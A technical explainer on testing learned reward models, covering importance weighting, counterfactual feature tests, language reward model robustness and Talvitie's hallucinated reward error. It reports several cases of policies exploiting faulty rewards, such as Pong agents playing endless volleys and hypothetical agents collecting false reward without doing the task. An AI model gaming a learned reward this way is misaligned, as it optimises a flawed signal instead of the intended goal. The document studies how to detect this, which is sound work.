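If the test data contain the right states in the wrong proportions, one can correct the proportions. Let d(s) be the share of the current policy's visits that go to state s, and q(s) its frequency in the test data. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) gives

E_d[(r̂(s) − r(s))²] = E_q[w(s)·(r̂(s) − r(s))²], with w(s) = d(s)/q(s)

The estimate from n test states is the average of their weighted squared errors. This requires q(s) to be above zero wherever d(s) is (*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2020). With the correct weights, the estimate is unbiased, but *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes such methods as unstable in small samples.

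In the 1,000-state example, the policy stays in the false state, so d = 1 there and q = 1/1,000. The weight is 1,000, and all other weights are 0. The expected value is (1/1,000) × 1,000 × 4 = 4, which is exactly the error the policy encounters. A particular test sample of 1,000 states, however, gives one of the following results:

| Times the false state appears | Probability | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
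|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | Undefined |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 12 or more | 3 or more |

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives exactly 4 whenever the false state appears. When it doesn't, the result is 0/0, which at least shows that something is missing.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the weighted sample. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives the usual formula, 1/Σw̄ᵢ², where the weights w̄ᵢ are scaled to add up to 1. It ranges from 1, when one observation has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal. Here, a thousand test states have an effective sample size of only one or two.

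A large effective sample size can still be misleading because it depends only on the states in the sample. Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time in the false state and divides the rest evenly among the hundred rewarding states. Each rewarding state now has a weight of 9, and the false state has a weight of 100. A typical sample that misses the false state contains about 100 draws from rewarding states, so its effective size is about 100. The estimated error is 0, while the true error is 0.4. The average weight should be 1, so a lower average can be a sign that the sample missed a state. But here the average would be about 0.9, with sampling noise of about 0.09, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

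Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the estimate steadier, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that it also makes the correction less complete. With a power of one half, the false state's weight falls from 1,000 to about 32, and the expected estimate falls from 4 to about 0.13.

Optimisation tends to put large weights where errors matter most. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) considers policies that maximise learned reward minus β times their KL divergence from a reference policy, which gives weights proportional to exp(r̂/β). Suppose a policy chooses one of the 1,000 states and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 1, it chooses the false state 0.6% of the time, and the weighted error is 0.025. At β = 0.1, it chooses that state more than 99% of the time, and the weighted error is 3.98.

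### Why weights can't replace missing data

Two environments can differ only in the reward of one state. A test sample without that state is the same in both, so any calculation from the sample gives the same answer, even if the head is right in one environment and wrong in the other. Reweighting only changes how much each observation counts, so it can't supply the missing state's reward.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same weights to retrain reward models for language models. Ackermann et al. point out that a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the condition on q always holds. But a finite dataset omits nearly all responses. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons,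 so a weight of 1,000 requires about a million times as much data as a weight of 1 for the same bound. The method nevertheless improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels, which suggests that moderate shifts leave enough useful data.

For language models, the ratio is easy to compute because both policies assign a known probability to each response, but an agent's visits also depend on the environment. One can multiply the ratios of action probabilities along a trajectory, but if the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 actions, the weight is about a million. One can instead estimate the visits by running the policy in the real environment, but those runs also give the head's error directly, without weights. Reweighting is therefore most useful when running the new policy would be too expensive or dangerous.

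### Fresh data from the current policy

Running the policy, when possible, is much more efficient. In the example where 10% of visits go to the false state, 50 independent visits would have a 0.5% chance of missing it, compared with a 37% chance for 1,000 states from the old test data.

Retraining on those visits, as an agent that keeps collecting data would, corrects the false state but also changes the policy. Suppose 20 worthless states had predicted rewards above 1, and each new label corrected only the state it came from. An agent that always chose the highest prediction would stay in each of these states in turn, and would reach a rewarding state only after 20 rounds of retraining. After the first round, the error on the visited state would be zero, but the regret would still be 10. A real network might correct several similar states at once, but it might also create new overestimates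 elsewhere.

Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward as the agent's behaviour changed. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented this.

Tien and colleagues had no such success. In each round, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair among them and every pair with an older trajectory, and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Data from the current policy are evidently not always enough, although longer retraining might have changed the result.

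Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied small language models over four rounds of relabelling, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, strong optimisation drove the true score below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive and was closer to the learned score. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. So did restarting the policy from its original version each round, because policies that had already exploited a faulty reward were hard to repair. In every round, the learned and true scores still diverged once the policy's outputs were different enough from those in its reward model's training data.

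## Changing one feature at a time to see what a reward model responds to

New data from the current policy can correct a reward head only if they separate the feature that determines reward from the features that accompany it. Some environments never separate them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get a coin that is always on the right. Agents trained there can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. This is a failure of the policy, but a reward head trained on the same data could also come to depend on the agent's position instead of the coin, like the head in the maze that depended on the lamp.

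An experimenter can separate the two features by moving the coin and checking whether the predicted reward moves with it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested learned rewards this way in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. Using data from an expert policy, they trained their networks by regression on the environment's own reward, the same way an agent trains its reward head.

### High reward whenever no goal was visible

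In the CoinFlipGoal environment, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 greyscale grid and gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, which is in either the top left or the bottom right. The network received an image from before each move (s) and one from after it (s′). The correct rule needs both, because s shows where the goal is and s′ shows whether the agent now covers it.

Michaud and colleagues first computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. The resulting saliency map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. The gradient was much larger for s′ than for s, so the network was probably not following the correct rule. They guessed that it predicted 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. In CoinFlipGoal, the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so this rule always gives the right reward.

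To test the guess, they drew three transitions that the environment never produces:

| Altered transition | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goals | 1 | About 0 |
| Agent covers one of many goals | 1 | Large negative number |

The results fit the guess, except that the prediction kept falling as they added goals.

The wrong rule did little harm in a second environment, TwoGoals, which always has a goal in both corners. The network predicted about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere, so reaching a goal still raised the prediction. Policies trained on the learned reward earned almost as much as policies trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals when the agent reached it, an agent trained on the learned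 reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

### Score displays in Atari games

For the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues gave the network four stacked frames and used occlusion maps, which record how much blurring one region of the image changes the prediction. Blurring regions works better than changing single pixels when the relevant objects are large. The most important region was usually the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest.

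Seaquest changes the displayed score on the step that gives the reward, while Breakout changes it one step later, too late to help predict the reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

A head that depends on the Seaquest score would be accurate in the real game whatever the policy did, because scoring points earns reward. In an imagined rollout, however, the world model would also have to predict the score, so the predicted reward would depend on whether the model got a few small digits right.

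They also trained policies with the score shown and with it removed. The learned rewards came from networks trained with the score shown.

| Game and training reward | Return, score shown | Return, score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout, learned reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |
| Seaquest, learned reward | 712 | 540 | −24% |

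In Seaquest, the policy trained on the learned reward lost less than the policy trained on the true reward, the opposite of what we would expect if losing the score had ruined the learned reward. In Breakout, where the predictions hadn't changed, the policy trained on the learned reward lost more. These differences may be noise, because there is only one figure for each condition and no measure of spread. They don't show that depending on the score made the Seaquest policy worse.

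Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they flag many changes in output that don't affect the policy, such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant.

Saliency maps are also weaker evidence than tests that alter the input. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2020) used counterfactual tests to check claims based on saliency maps of Atari agents, and concluded that such maps are more useful for forming hypotheses about an agent's behavior than for explaining it. A map can suggest which feature to test, but it doesn't show what rule the network applies to it.

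### The test as a procedure

With a controllable simulator, one can test a reward head on any pair of features that the simulator can change separately:

1. Choose a feature that determines reward according to the environment's code, and one that merely accompanies it in the training data.
2. Save a simulator state and make four versions of it: one with both features, one with each feature alone and one with neither. Keep everything else the same, including the random seed.
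3. Run the same actions in each version, and record the observations and the true reward.
4. Encode each sequence of observations from its beginning and record the head's prediction. Changing only the last frame isn't enough, because the latent state also carries a memory of earlier ones.
5. For each two versions that differ in one feature, compare the change in the prediction with the change in true reward.
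6. Repeat this from many starting states. Report the average change and how often it goes in the right direction.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that reward learning is most useful when there is no true reward to compare against. A reward head can be compared with the true reward because the simulator supplies it in every version.

Suppose CoinRun gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin, and the test produces these results:

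| | At the right-hand end | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin | True 1, predicted 1.0 | True 1, predicted 0.1 |
| Not touching the coin | True 0, predicted 0.9 | True 0, predicted 0.0 |

The ordinary game supplies only the top left and bottom right cells, where the head makes no error. Adding the coin without changing the position should raise the prediction by 1, but it raises it by only 0.1 in either column. Moving to the right-hand end without changing contact with the coin should make no difference, but it raises the prediction by 0.9 in either row, so the head depends almost entirely on position. The bottom left cell, at the right-hand end without the coin, is the dangerous one because a policy would pursue its false reward of 0.9. For CoinFlipGoal, the transitions with no goal and with two goals fill the two cells that the ordinary game doesn't supply, and the network was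 wrong in both.

All four cells are necessary. Consider a head that predicts 1 only if the agent touches a coin at the right-hand end, and 0 in the other three cells. If the experimenter starts from an ordinary rewarded state and removes the coin, the prediction correctly falls from 1 to 0. The fault appears only when the experimenter moves the coin and the agent elsewhere together, because the prediction falls to 0 while the true reward is still 1. This head never predicts a false reward, but it would give an agent no reason to collect a coin in the middle of a level.

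### How often a learned reward settles on the wrong feature

Chen and colleagues built six gridworld tasks, called Confusing Minigrid, in which a second feature accompanies reward. In three of them, the agent observes a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts reward, but a policy can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour. For example, keys in one task are mostly yellow in the training version but can have any colour in the test version. The misleading arrangement occurs with 90% probability in training, so unlike CoinRun, these tasks include some examples that separate the features.

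Chen and colleagues learned the rewards from comparisons between rollouts in a fixed dataset. They tested ordinary preference learning against their own method, IMPEC, which picks the rollout whose rank it estimates would most reduce uncertainty about the network's weights. IMPEC uses a few comparisons to place that rollout in a ranked list, then derives further comparisons from its position.

In a task with a strip of lava between the agent and the goal, ordinary preference learning led to an average return of 8.7 over five runs (standard deviation 12.8), compared with 17.7 for IMPEC (standard deviation 2.0). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how many runs learned to reward the wrong feature. In a separate comparison of 25 runs each, 6 runs failed with ordinary preference learning and 2 with IMPEC, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). IMPEC had the higher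 mean return on all six tasks, but the p-value was below 0.05 on only one.

More data also helped ordinary runs on the lava task, but some still failed with 900 comparisons, and the results only became as consistent as IMPEC's were with 300 when the runs used 1,500.

The same data and training method can therefore produce a sound reward in one run and a faulty one in the next. Passing the counterfactual test is some evidence that a head is sound, but much weaker evidence that a head retrained from a different random initialization would be.

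### Editing the observation, the simulator or the latent state

Editing the observation is often the easiest way to change a feature, and it works on recorded data without a simulator. But someone has to work out the true reward for the edited observation, and the edit may change more than intended. For example, painting out a coin might leave a patch of background that appears in no real frame.

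Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with text in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had a language model rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. The rewrites also corrected the typos. For one review, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it. When they had the review rewritten again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, which is presumably correct because neither contains the typos.

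The same correction might work for images, by painting the coin out, painting it back in, and comparing the two painted versions. Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works if the side effects of editing don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on reward simply adds to that of the tested feature.

Resetting the simulator avoids these side effects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactuals for text intractable, because everything else that produced the original answer would have to stay the same. A simulator with a fixed random seed can meet that condition, and it also calculates the true reward. However, some features cannot be changed separately. If the episode always ends when the agent touches the coin, the experimenter may have to change the game's code to separate the two. Physical robots are harder to control, but swapping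 the colours of two cubes, as Hwang and colleagues did, doesn't require a simulator.

One can also edit the latent state directly, for example by shifting it along a direction that a probe (a small regression model trained to read a variable from the latent state) associates with the coin. This is riskier because the result may be a state that the encoder never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. They also found that three common editing methods moved the internal states of real networks away from their natural distribution.

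A prediction for such an edited state can mean very little. Suppose the natural states lie exactly on the circle h₁² + h₂² = 1, and one head predicts h₁² while another predicts 1 − h₂². The two heads agree on every natural state, so no real observation could distinguish them. At the edited state (1, 1), however, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

Grant and colleagues call an edit's departure from natural states harmless if it has no effect on later layers, as a change perpendicular to a linear head's weight vector has no effect on the head's output. A departure is harmful if it activates parts of the network that natural states leave inactive. Even then, the output can seem to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis.

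*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) checks edited states with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average natural state, relative to the natural spread in that direction. If natural states are spread evenly around the circle, each has a distance of 1.41 and (1, 1) has a distance of 2, so the check would flag (1, 1). But it would miss the centre of the circle, which has a distance of 0 even though the encoder never produces it. The two heads disagree there as well.

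Reading the head's weights doesn't replace these tests. Nadaf used the weights of two language reward models to calculate each component's direct contribution to the reward, then measured each component's effect by swapping its activity between preferred and rejected responses. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the components in the same order. Some of the disagreement might come from swaps that produced unnatural states.

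A test that re-encodes real observations does not directly evaluate the reward head on latent states from imagined rollouts, so a head that passes can still fail on those states.

### Recent tests of language reward models

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the final answer in solutions to math problems. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one should lower the reward. They compared a standard reward model with two earlier alternatives, GoalRM and InfoRM, and their own CausalRM, which tries to separate the information that determines reward from the rest. The table also shows how well each model ranked held-out pairs and how often a language model trained on its rewards solved problems.

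| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Mean change in reward | Share of rewards that fell | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 70.1% | −0.76 | 86.1% | 74.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | −0.62 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Standard | 67.9% | −0.48 | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | −0.25 | 29.1% | 48.0% |

Policy accuracy was 66.9% before this training, so optimising InfoRM's reward seriously damaged the policy. InfoRM's held-out accuracy was less than two points below the standard model's, which was little indication of the problem. The answer test was a much clearer indication, although both measures put the four models in the same order. InfoRM's results also show why it helps to report both the average and the share, because its average reward fell even though most of its individual rewards didn't. Four models are too few to establish how well the test predicts policy performance, and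 the developers of the winning model ran the experiment.

A sound reward model should also ignore features that merely accompany good answers. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred training responses and 20% of rejected ones, then added it to each test response with a probability of 30%, whether preferred or rejected. Compared with training and testing without the phrase, accuracy on dialogue was 11.4 points lower for the standard model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

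Their check for response length is weaker because it compares existing responses of different lengths, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems. When Reber and colleagues rewrote the same responses to different lengths, the apparent preference for long responses in several reward models shrank substantially.

*DynaCF* (2026) edits only the style of the preferred response, then measures how much the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses changes and whether the preference reverses. If no valid edit is available, it sets the sensitivity score to 0, the same score a perfectly stable preference gets. That may be convenient in training, but a test of a reward head should count features without a valid edit as untested.

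### Features that nobody listed

The counterfactual test can only find dependence on features that someone thought to change. CoinRun's coin and its position are obvious candidates, but people might not have thought to list the Reacher arm's angular velocity before the policy began to spin it. Yang and colleagues likewise note that it is hard to anticipate every pattern a language model policy might exploit. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give a false sense of security for this reason.

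With 20 features that are each present or absent, changing one at a time requires only 20 altered versions of a state, while testing every combination requires about a million. However, single changes can miss a fault that depends on two features together, as with the head that predicts reward only for a coin at the right-hand end.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search in language reward models. It generates descriptions of behaviours a model might reward, then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both rewards change as expected. A similar method could use saliency maps or the states a trained policy visits to propose features to test in a reward head. The visited states are better for finding features the policy exploits, but only once it has begun to exploit them.

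## Comparing model and environment rewards step by step in the Shooter game

Counterfactual tests alter states of the real environment, but a world model also produces states that the environment never would. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) used a small video game called Shooter to study what reward to predict in such states.

The player moves a spaceship left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets near the top. Each shot gives a reward of -1. Hitting a target gives 10, or 20 if the bullet hits the bullseye in the middle. The target then explodes, and the explosion shows whether the hit gave 10 or 20, so a reward function can work by recognising explosions.

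### Explosions that never occur in the game

The agent's world model predicts each pixel of the next image from the pixels around it in the current one. In one version of the experiment, this neighbourhood is 7 pixels wide and 5 high. When a bullet is just below a target, the bullet lies outside the neighbourhood of some pixels that are about to explode. The model predicts those pixels as if there were no bullet, so it produces a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

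Real data can't determine the reward for this image, because every recorded reward belongs to an image that the game produced. Two reward functions can agree on all of those images while one gives the malformed explosion 20 and the other gives it 0. The rules of the game also define no reward for an image that can't occur.

For planning, the best prediction is 20, because the real game would have given a reward of 20 after the same actions. Talvitie notes that this interpretation is specific to this model. A model with a different flaw might produce the same image after a miss.

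Someone who knew the game would probably write a reward function that looks for the correct explosions and returns 0 if it finds none. That function would be right on every real image and score perfectly on a held-out test. But a planner using it with this world model would calculate that each shot reduces reward by 1 and hitting a bullseye adds nothing, so it would stop shooting at bullseyes.

### Running the model and the game in parallel

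Talvitie's solution is to take the reward from the real game after the same actions. Start the model and the environment in the same state, run one sequence of actions in both, and compare the rewards at each step. The discounted sum of the differences is the hallucinated reward error:

H = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E[ |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)| ], for t = 1 to T

Here sₜ is the real state at step t, zₜ is the model's state at that step, R is the real reward, R̂ is the predicted reward, and T is the length of the rollout. The two states are the same at the first step. The expectation averages over starting states, action sequences and any randomness in the model. The formula does not compare the states directly.

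Suppose the agent fires one shot that hits a bullseye two steps later, and γ = 0.9. The model gets one pixel wrong at step 2 and draws a malformed explosion at step 3. The table compares the hand-written explosion rule with a reward head trained on model states.

| Step | Real state | Model state | Real reward | Head trained on model states | Explosion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ship fires | The same | −1 | −1 | −1 |
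| 2 | Bullet in flight | One wrong pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bullseye explodes | Malformed explosion | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Return | | | 15.2 | 15.2 | −1 |
| Hallucinated reward error | | | | 0 | 16.2 |

The model's state is wrong at two of the three steps, but the head's rewards all match the environment's, so the head's predicted return is exact. The explosion rule predicts a loss of 1. A planner that relies on the rule will prefer not to shoot, which earns 0 instead of 15.2. If the head is also exact on real images, no test on real images can distinguish the head from the rule.

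### What the theorems guarantee

Talvitie's two main theorems assume a deterministic environment, where the same state and action always lead to the same next state, though the model can still be random. The theorems also assume a "blind" rollout policy, which chooses actions without regard to the state, for example at random or from a list fixed in advance.

Let Q(s, a) be the true expected return over T steps from taking action a in state s and then following the rollout policy, and let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction. Theorem 5 is then

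E[ |Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)| ] ≤ H

The average error in predicted return is never larger than the hallucinated reward error, which in turn limits how much return the planner can lose. The first bound holds because, for any sequence of actions, the error in return is a discounted sum of differences between real and predicted rewards. Some of these differences may cancel, so replacing each one with its absolute value cannot make the sum smaller.

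Theorem 6 compares H with the usual way of judging a model, which adds the reward error on real states to the error of the dynamics:

H ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E[ |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(sₜ, aₜ)| ] + 2M Σₜ γᵗ E[ 1 − P̂(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

The second sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. P̂(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the model, starting from its own state, produces the correct next state, and M is the width of the reward range. The right-hand side treats the predicted reward in every wrong state as being as wrong as possible.

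In the example, the head and the explosion rule are both exact on real states, so the first sum is 0. Rewards range from −1 to 20, so M is 21. The model never produces the correct next state, so the second sum contributes 42 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 71.8 for both. The usual measure therefore gives them the same poor score, although one of them predicts the return perfectly.

Theorem 5 contains no separate term for errors in the dynamics. Talvitie points out that dynamics unrelated to the real environment could in principle give the best reward predictions, and that systems such as Value Prediction Networks train their dynamics only to improve reward predictions. Training dynamics this way may be much harder than learning to predict states, especially when rewards are sparse.

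A low hallucinated reward error guarantees accurate returns, but the error can also be high when the returns are nearly accurate. Suppose the model draws a correct bullseye explosion one step early, at step 2 instead of step 3. The predicted return is too high by only 18 − 16.2 = 1.8, which would hardly affect planning. The hallucinated reward error, however, is 18 + 16.2 = 34.2, because it counts both a false reward and a missed one. Recall at the exact reward step also penalizes this small timing error, since it counts the reward as missed.

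### How Talvitie set up the experiments

At every step, the planner tried each available action in the model, followed it with random actions, and averaged the predicted return over 50 rollouts of 20 steps. It then took the action with the highest average. The discount factor was 0.9.

Training alternated between improving the model and planning with it. Each iteration added 500 parallel rollouts. Half started from states the current plan visited, and nearly all the others from or just after states an optimal policy visited. The data therefore included good states the current plan might have avoided. After each iteration, Talvitie ran the new policy for a 30-step episode and averaged its discounted return over 50 independent trials.

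The experiments compared three rewards:

- a "perfect" reward function, which recognises the game's real explosions and subtracts 1 for a shot
- a reward trained on real states and their rewards
- a reward trained on model states, each paired with the real reward at the same step of the parallel rollout.

The two learned rewards were linear functions of every possible 3 × 3 pattern of pixels at every position. These features can represent the perfect function exactly, so both learned rewards had the capacity to match it on real images.

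Talvitie also trained the dynamics with two algorithms. DAgger-MC learned to predict the next real image from the current real one. Hallucinated DAgger-MC learned to predict it from the model's own, possibly wrong, image, which helps a rollout recover after a mistake.

Talvitie (2016) found in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this second method can become unstable if a single model learns from its own long rollouts. If a target vanishes from the model's image but remains in the real one, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere, which makes its next rollouts worse. The 2018 experiments therefore trained the dynamics on at most the first two steps of each rollout. They trained the reward on the whole rollout, because reward predictions don't affect which images follow in a random rollout.

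### Accurate models, moving bullseyes and small neighbourhoods

The table summarises the results for Hallucinated DAgger-MC.

| Version of the game | Perfect reward function | Reward trained on real states | Reward trained on model states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than the perfect function | About as good as DAgger-MC |
| Moving bullseyes | Much better than DAgger-MC | Better than the perfect function | Best of the three |
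| Small neighbourhood | Failed | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

The first version used a 7 × 7 neighbourhood for each pixel, which is enough to predict every pixel correctly. DAgger-MC did about as well as a planner with a perfect model. Hallucinated DAgger-MC learned its dynamics from noisier data, but training the reward on model states made up for this.

In the second version, the bullseyes moved from side to side. The model received only one image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre will go next. DAgger-MC failed badly because mistakes about the bullseyes spread through its rollouts until the rollouts were useless. Training the reward on model states made even DAgger-MC perform better than random play.

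The third version used the 7 × 5 neighbourhood. No model with that neighbourhood can reproduce the shape of the explosions correctly, so better training of the dynamics couldn't fix them. Only a reward fitted to the malformed explosions could compensate, and training on model states made the most difference in this version.

The reward trained on real states beat the perfect function in all three versions. According to Talvitie, this happened because the perfect function needs exact pixel patterns, which flawed rollouts often lack, while the learned reward generalised to images it had never been trained on. That generalisation was partly luck, since the training data did not determine what the learned reward would predict for those images.

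These results show that a reward function can be exact on all real states and still ruin planning, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Shooter is a toy game with flaws that Talvitie built in, and the training required resetting the game to chosen states and knowing an optimal policy in advance. Talvitie also chose the best of five learning rates for each method, although the ranking of the methods held across a wide range of rates.

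### Correction or semantic drift

Suppose a reward head predicted 0 for the malformed explosion before training on model states and predicts 20 afterward. If its predictions for real images haven't changed, the new prediction is a correction, because the head's output now matches environment reward in more of the situations where the planner uses it.

The reward head is harder to judge when the model draws an image that occurs in the real game, but at the wrong time. Suppose the model sometimes loses a bullet and draws an intact target when the real target has just exploded. Intact targets are common in the real game and give no reward. If the real reward was 20 in a quarter of the cases where the model drew this image and 0 in the rest, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 5. A head that predicts 5 is more accurate on average in the model's rollouts, but it gives a false reward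 of 5 to an ordinary real image.

This compromise works only while the agent keeps shooting at the same rate. A policy that never shoots would always see intact targets and collect a predicted reward of 5 per step, while the real game gave it no reward. Talvitie's planner partly avoids this problem because its rollouts, like the training rollouts, always use random actions after the first. An actor that optimises every action in an imagined rollout could find the false reward.

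Distinguishing correction from drift requires both the reward error on real states and the hallucinated reward error, measured before and after training. Talvitie's analysis also has a separate term for each error.

| Error on real states | Hallucinated reward error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls | Correction |
| Rises | Falls | The head fits the model's mistakes at the expense of real states |
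| Rises | Rises | The head tracks reward less well everywhere |
| Unchanged | Rises | The world model has changed, or its rollouts reach new states |

An unchanged error on real states doesn't rule out semantic drift, but counterfactual tests on real states can check for it. Running the same head with a later world model checkpoint is also useful. If the hallucinated reward error rises sharply, the head had probably fitted mistakes that only the earlier checkpoint made.

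The hallucinated reward error matters more for choosing actions in the model, because the planner applies the reward head to model states. But if the head has lost accuracy on real states to gain it on model states, its outputs no longer have a meaning independent of the world model, and anyone using it to monitor the agent in the real environment would get wrong reward estimates.

### The same training in a Dreamer agent

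*Perception into Imagination* adds similar training to an agent based on DreamerV3. The world model starts from every fourth step of a replayed sequence and predicts 15 steps ahead, using the recorded actions but no new observations. An extra loss then trains only the reward head to predict the rewards the agent received. The ordinary reward loss still applies to latent states corrected by observations, which should limit any damage to predictions on real states.

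The extra loss had mixed effects on return:

| Task | Return without the extra loss | Return with it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze, 9 × 9 | 19.12 | 19.69 | +0.57 (−1.55 to 2.70) |
| Memory Maze, 13 × 13 | 23.37 | 18.98 | −4.39 (−8.16 to −0.61) |
| MiniWorld | 18.09 | 20.83 | +2.74 (1.16 to 4.33) |

In the smaller maze, the extra loss raised the score for predicting reward at remembered goals from 0.05 to 0.15 but did not clearly increase return. In the larger maze, return fell in all six pairs of runs. The head in these comparisons had no direct access to the agent's stored memory of the goal's location. It may have learned to predict an in-between value, like the head that predicts 5 for every intact target. Combining the extra loss with direct access produced the highest return on all three tasks, but the experiments never tested access without the extra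 loss, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

### Recorded actions and the actions a planner chooses

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) show how differently a reward head can behave on imagined states if it never trains on them. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, they trained a world model on human play of LunarLander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently and a crash gives a reward of −100. The head predicted about −80 when the latent state included the observation of a recorded crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to imagine the crash 25 steps ahead.

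Some of this shortfall could come from uncertainty about timing, which can lead a reward head to spread one reward over several steps. Adding up the predictions around the crash would help show whether the model spread the penalty out or missed it.

Smolyanskiy and Shock also measured the error in total predicted reward along recorded actions, and tested whether it could predict that a planner was about to fail. In some training runs, the planner's landings improved for a while and then collapsed. Among 108 candidate warning signs in 17 runs, the trend in this error was the best, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in absolute value. That correlation wasn't significant after correcting for the number of candidates, and it almost disappeared in 12 new runs. The error kept improving through training in 10 of those 12 runs, and the other two had never landed well.

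The planner in these experiments considered 384 sequences of 25 actions at a time and repeatedly shifted its search towards those with the highest predicted return. Recorded human actions may not reach the states this search favours. Random actions are suitable for testing the model used by Talvitie's planner, which only averages random rollouts, but not for testing one used by a planner that searches. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 leads to a false reward of 20 at the third step and all other predictions are exact. The average hallucinated reward error is 16.2/1,000, or about 0.016, but a planner that compares all 1,000 sequences may well choose the false one. The test should therefore run the planner's own choices in the real environment.

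### Random environments and policies that react to the state

In a random environment, even a perfect model can have a high hallucinated reward error. Talvitie (2016) gives the example of a coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. If the coin lands heads in the real environment and tails in the model, the two rollouts disagree at every later step, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

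The comparison can favour a worse model. Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 0. A perfect model disagrees with the environment in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of parallel rollouts, while a model that always predicts heads disagrees in only 20%. The second model has the lower error, but it predicts an average reward of 1 instead of 0.8. Theorem 5 still holds, since its proof doesn't depend on a deterministic environment, but minimising the hallucinated reward error no longer leads to the right model.

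One solution is to run the same actions many times in both the model and the environment and compare the average rewards at each step. The perfect model then has an error of 0, and the model that always predicts heads has an error of 0.2. This method requires resetting the environment to the same state many times, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

One can correct for the model's randomness even with a single real rollout. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in value predictions. It shows that the squared error between single samples includes the variance of the model's own predictions, and so favours models that vary too little. Its correction averages several model samples and subtracts an estimate of the variance.

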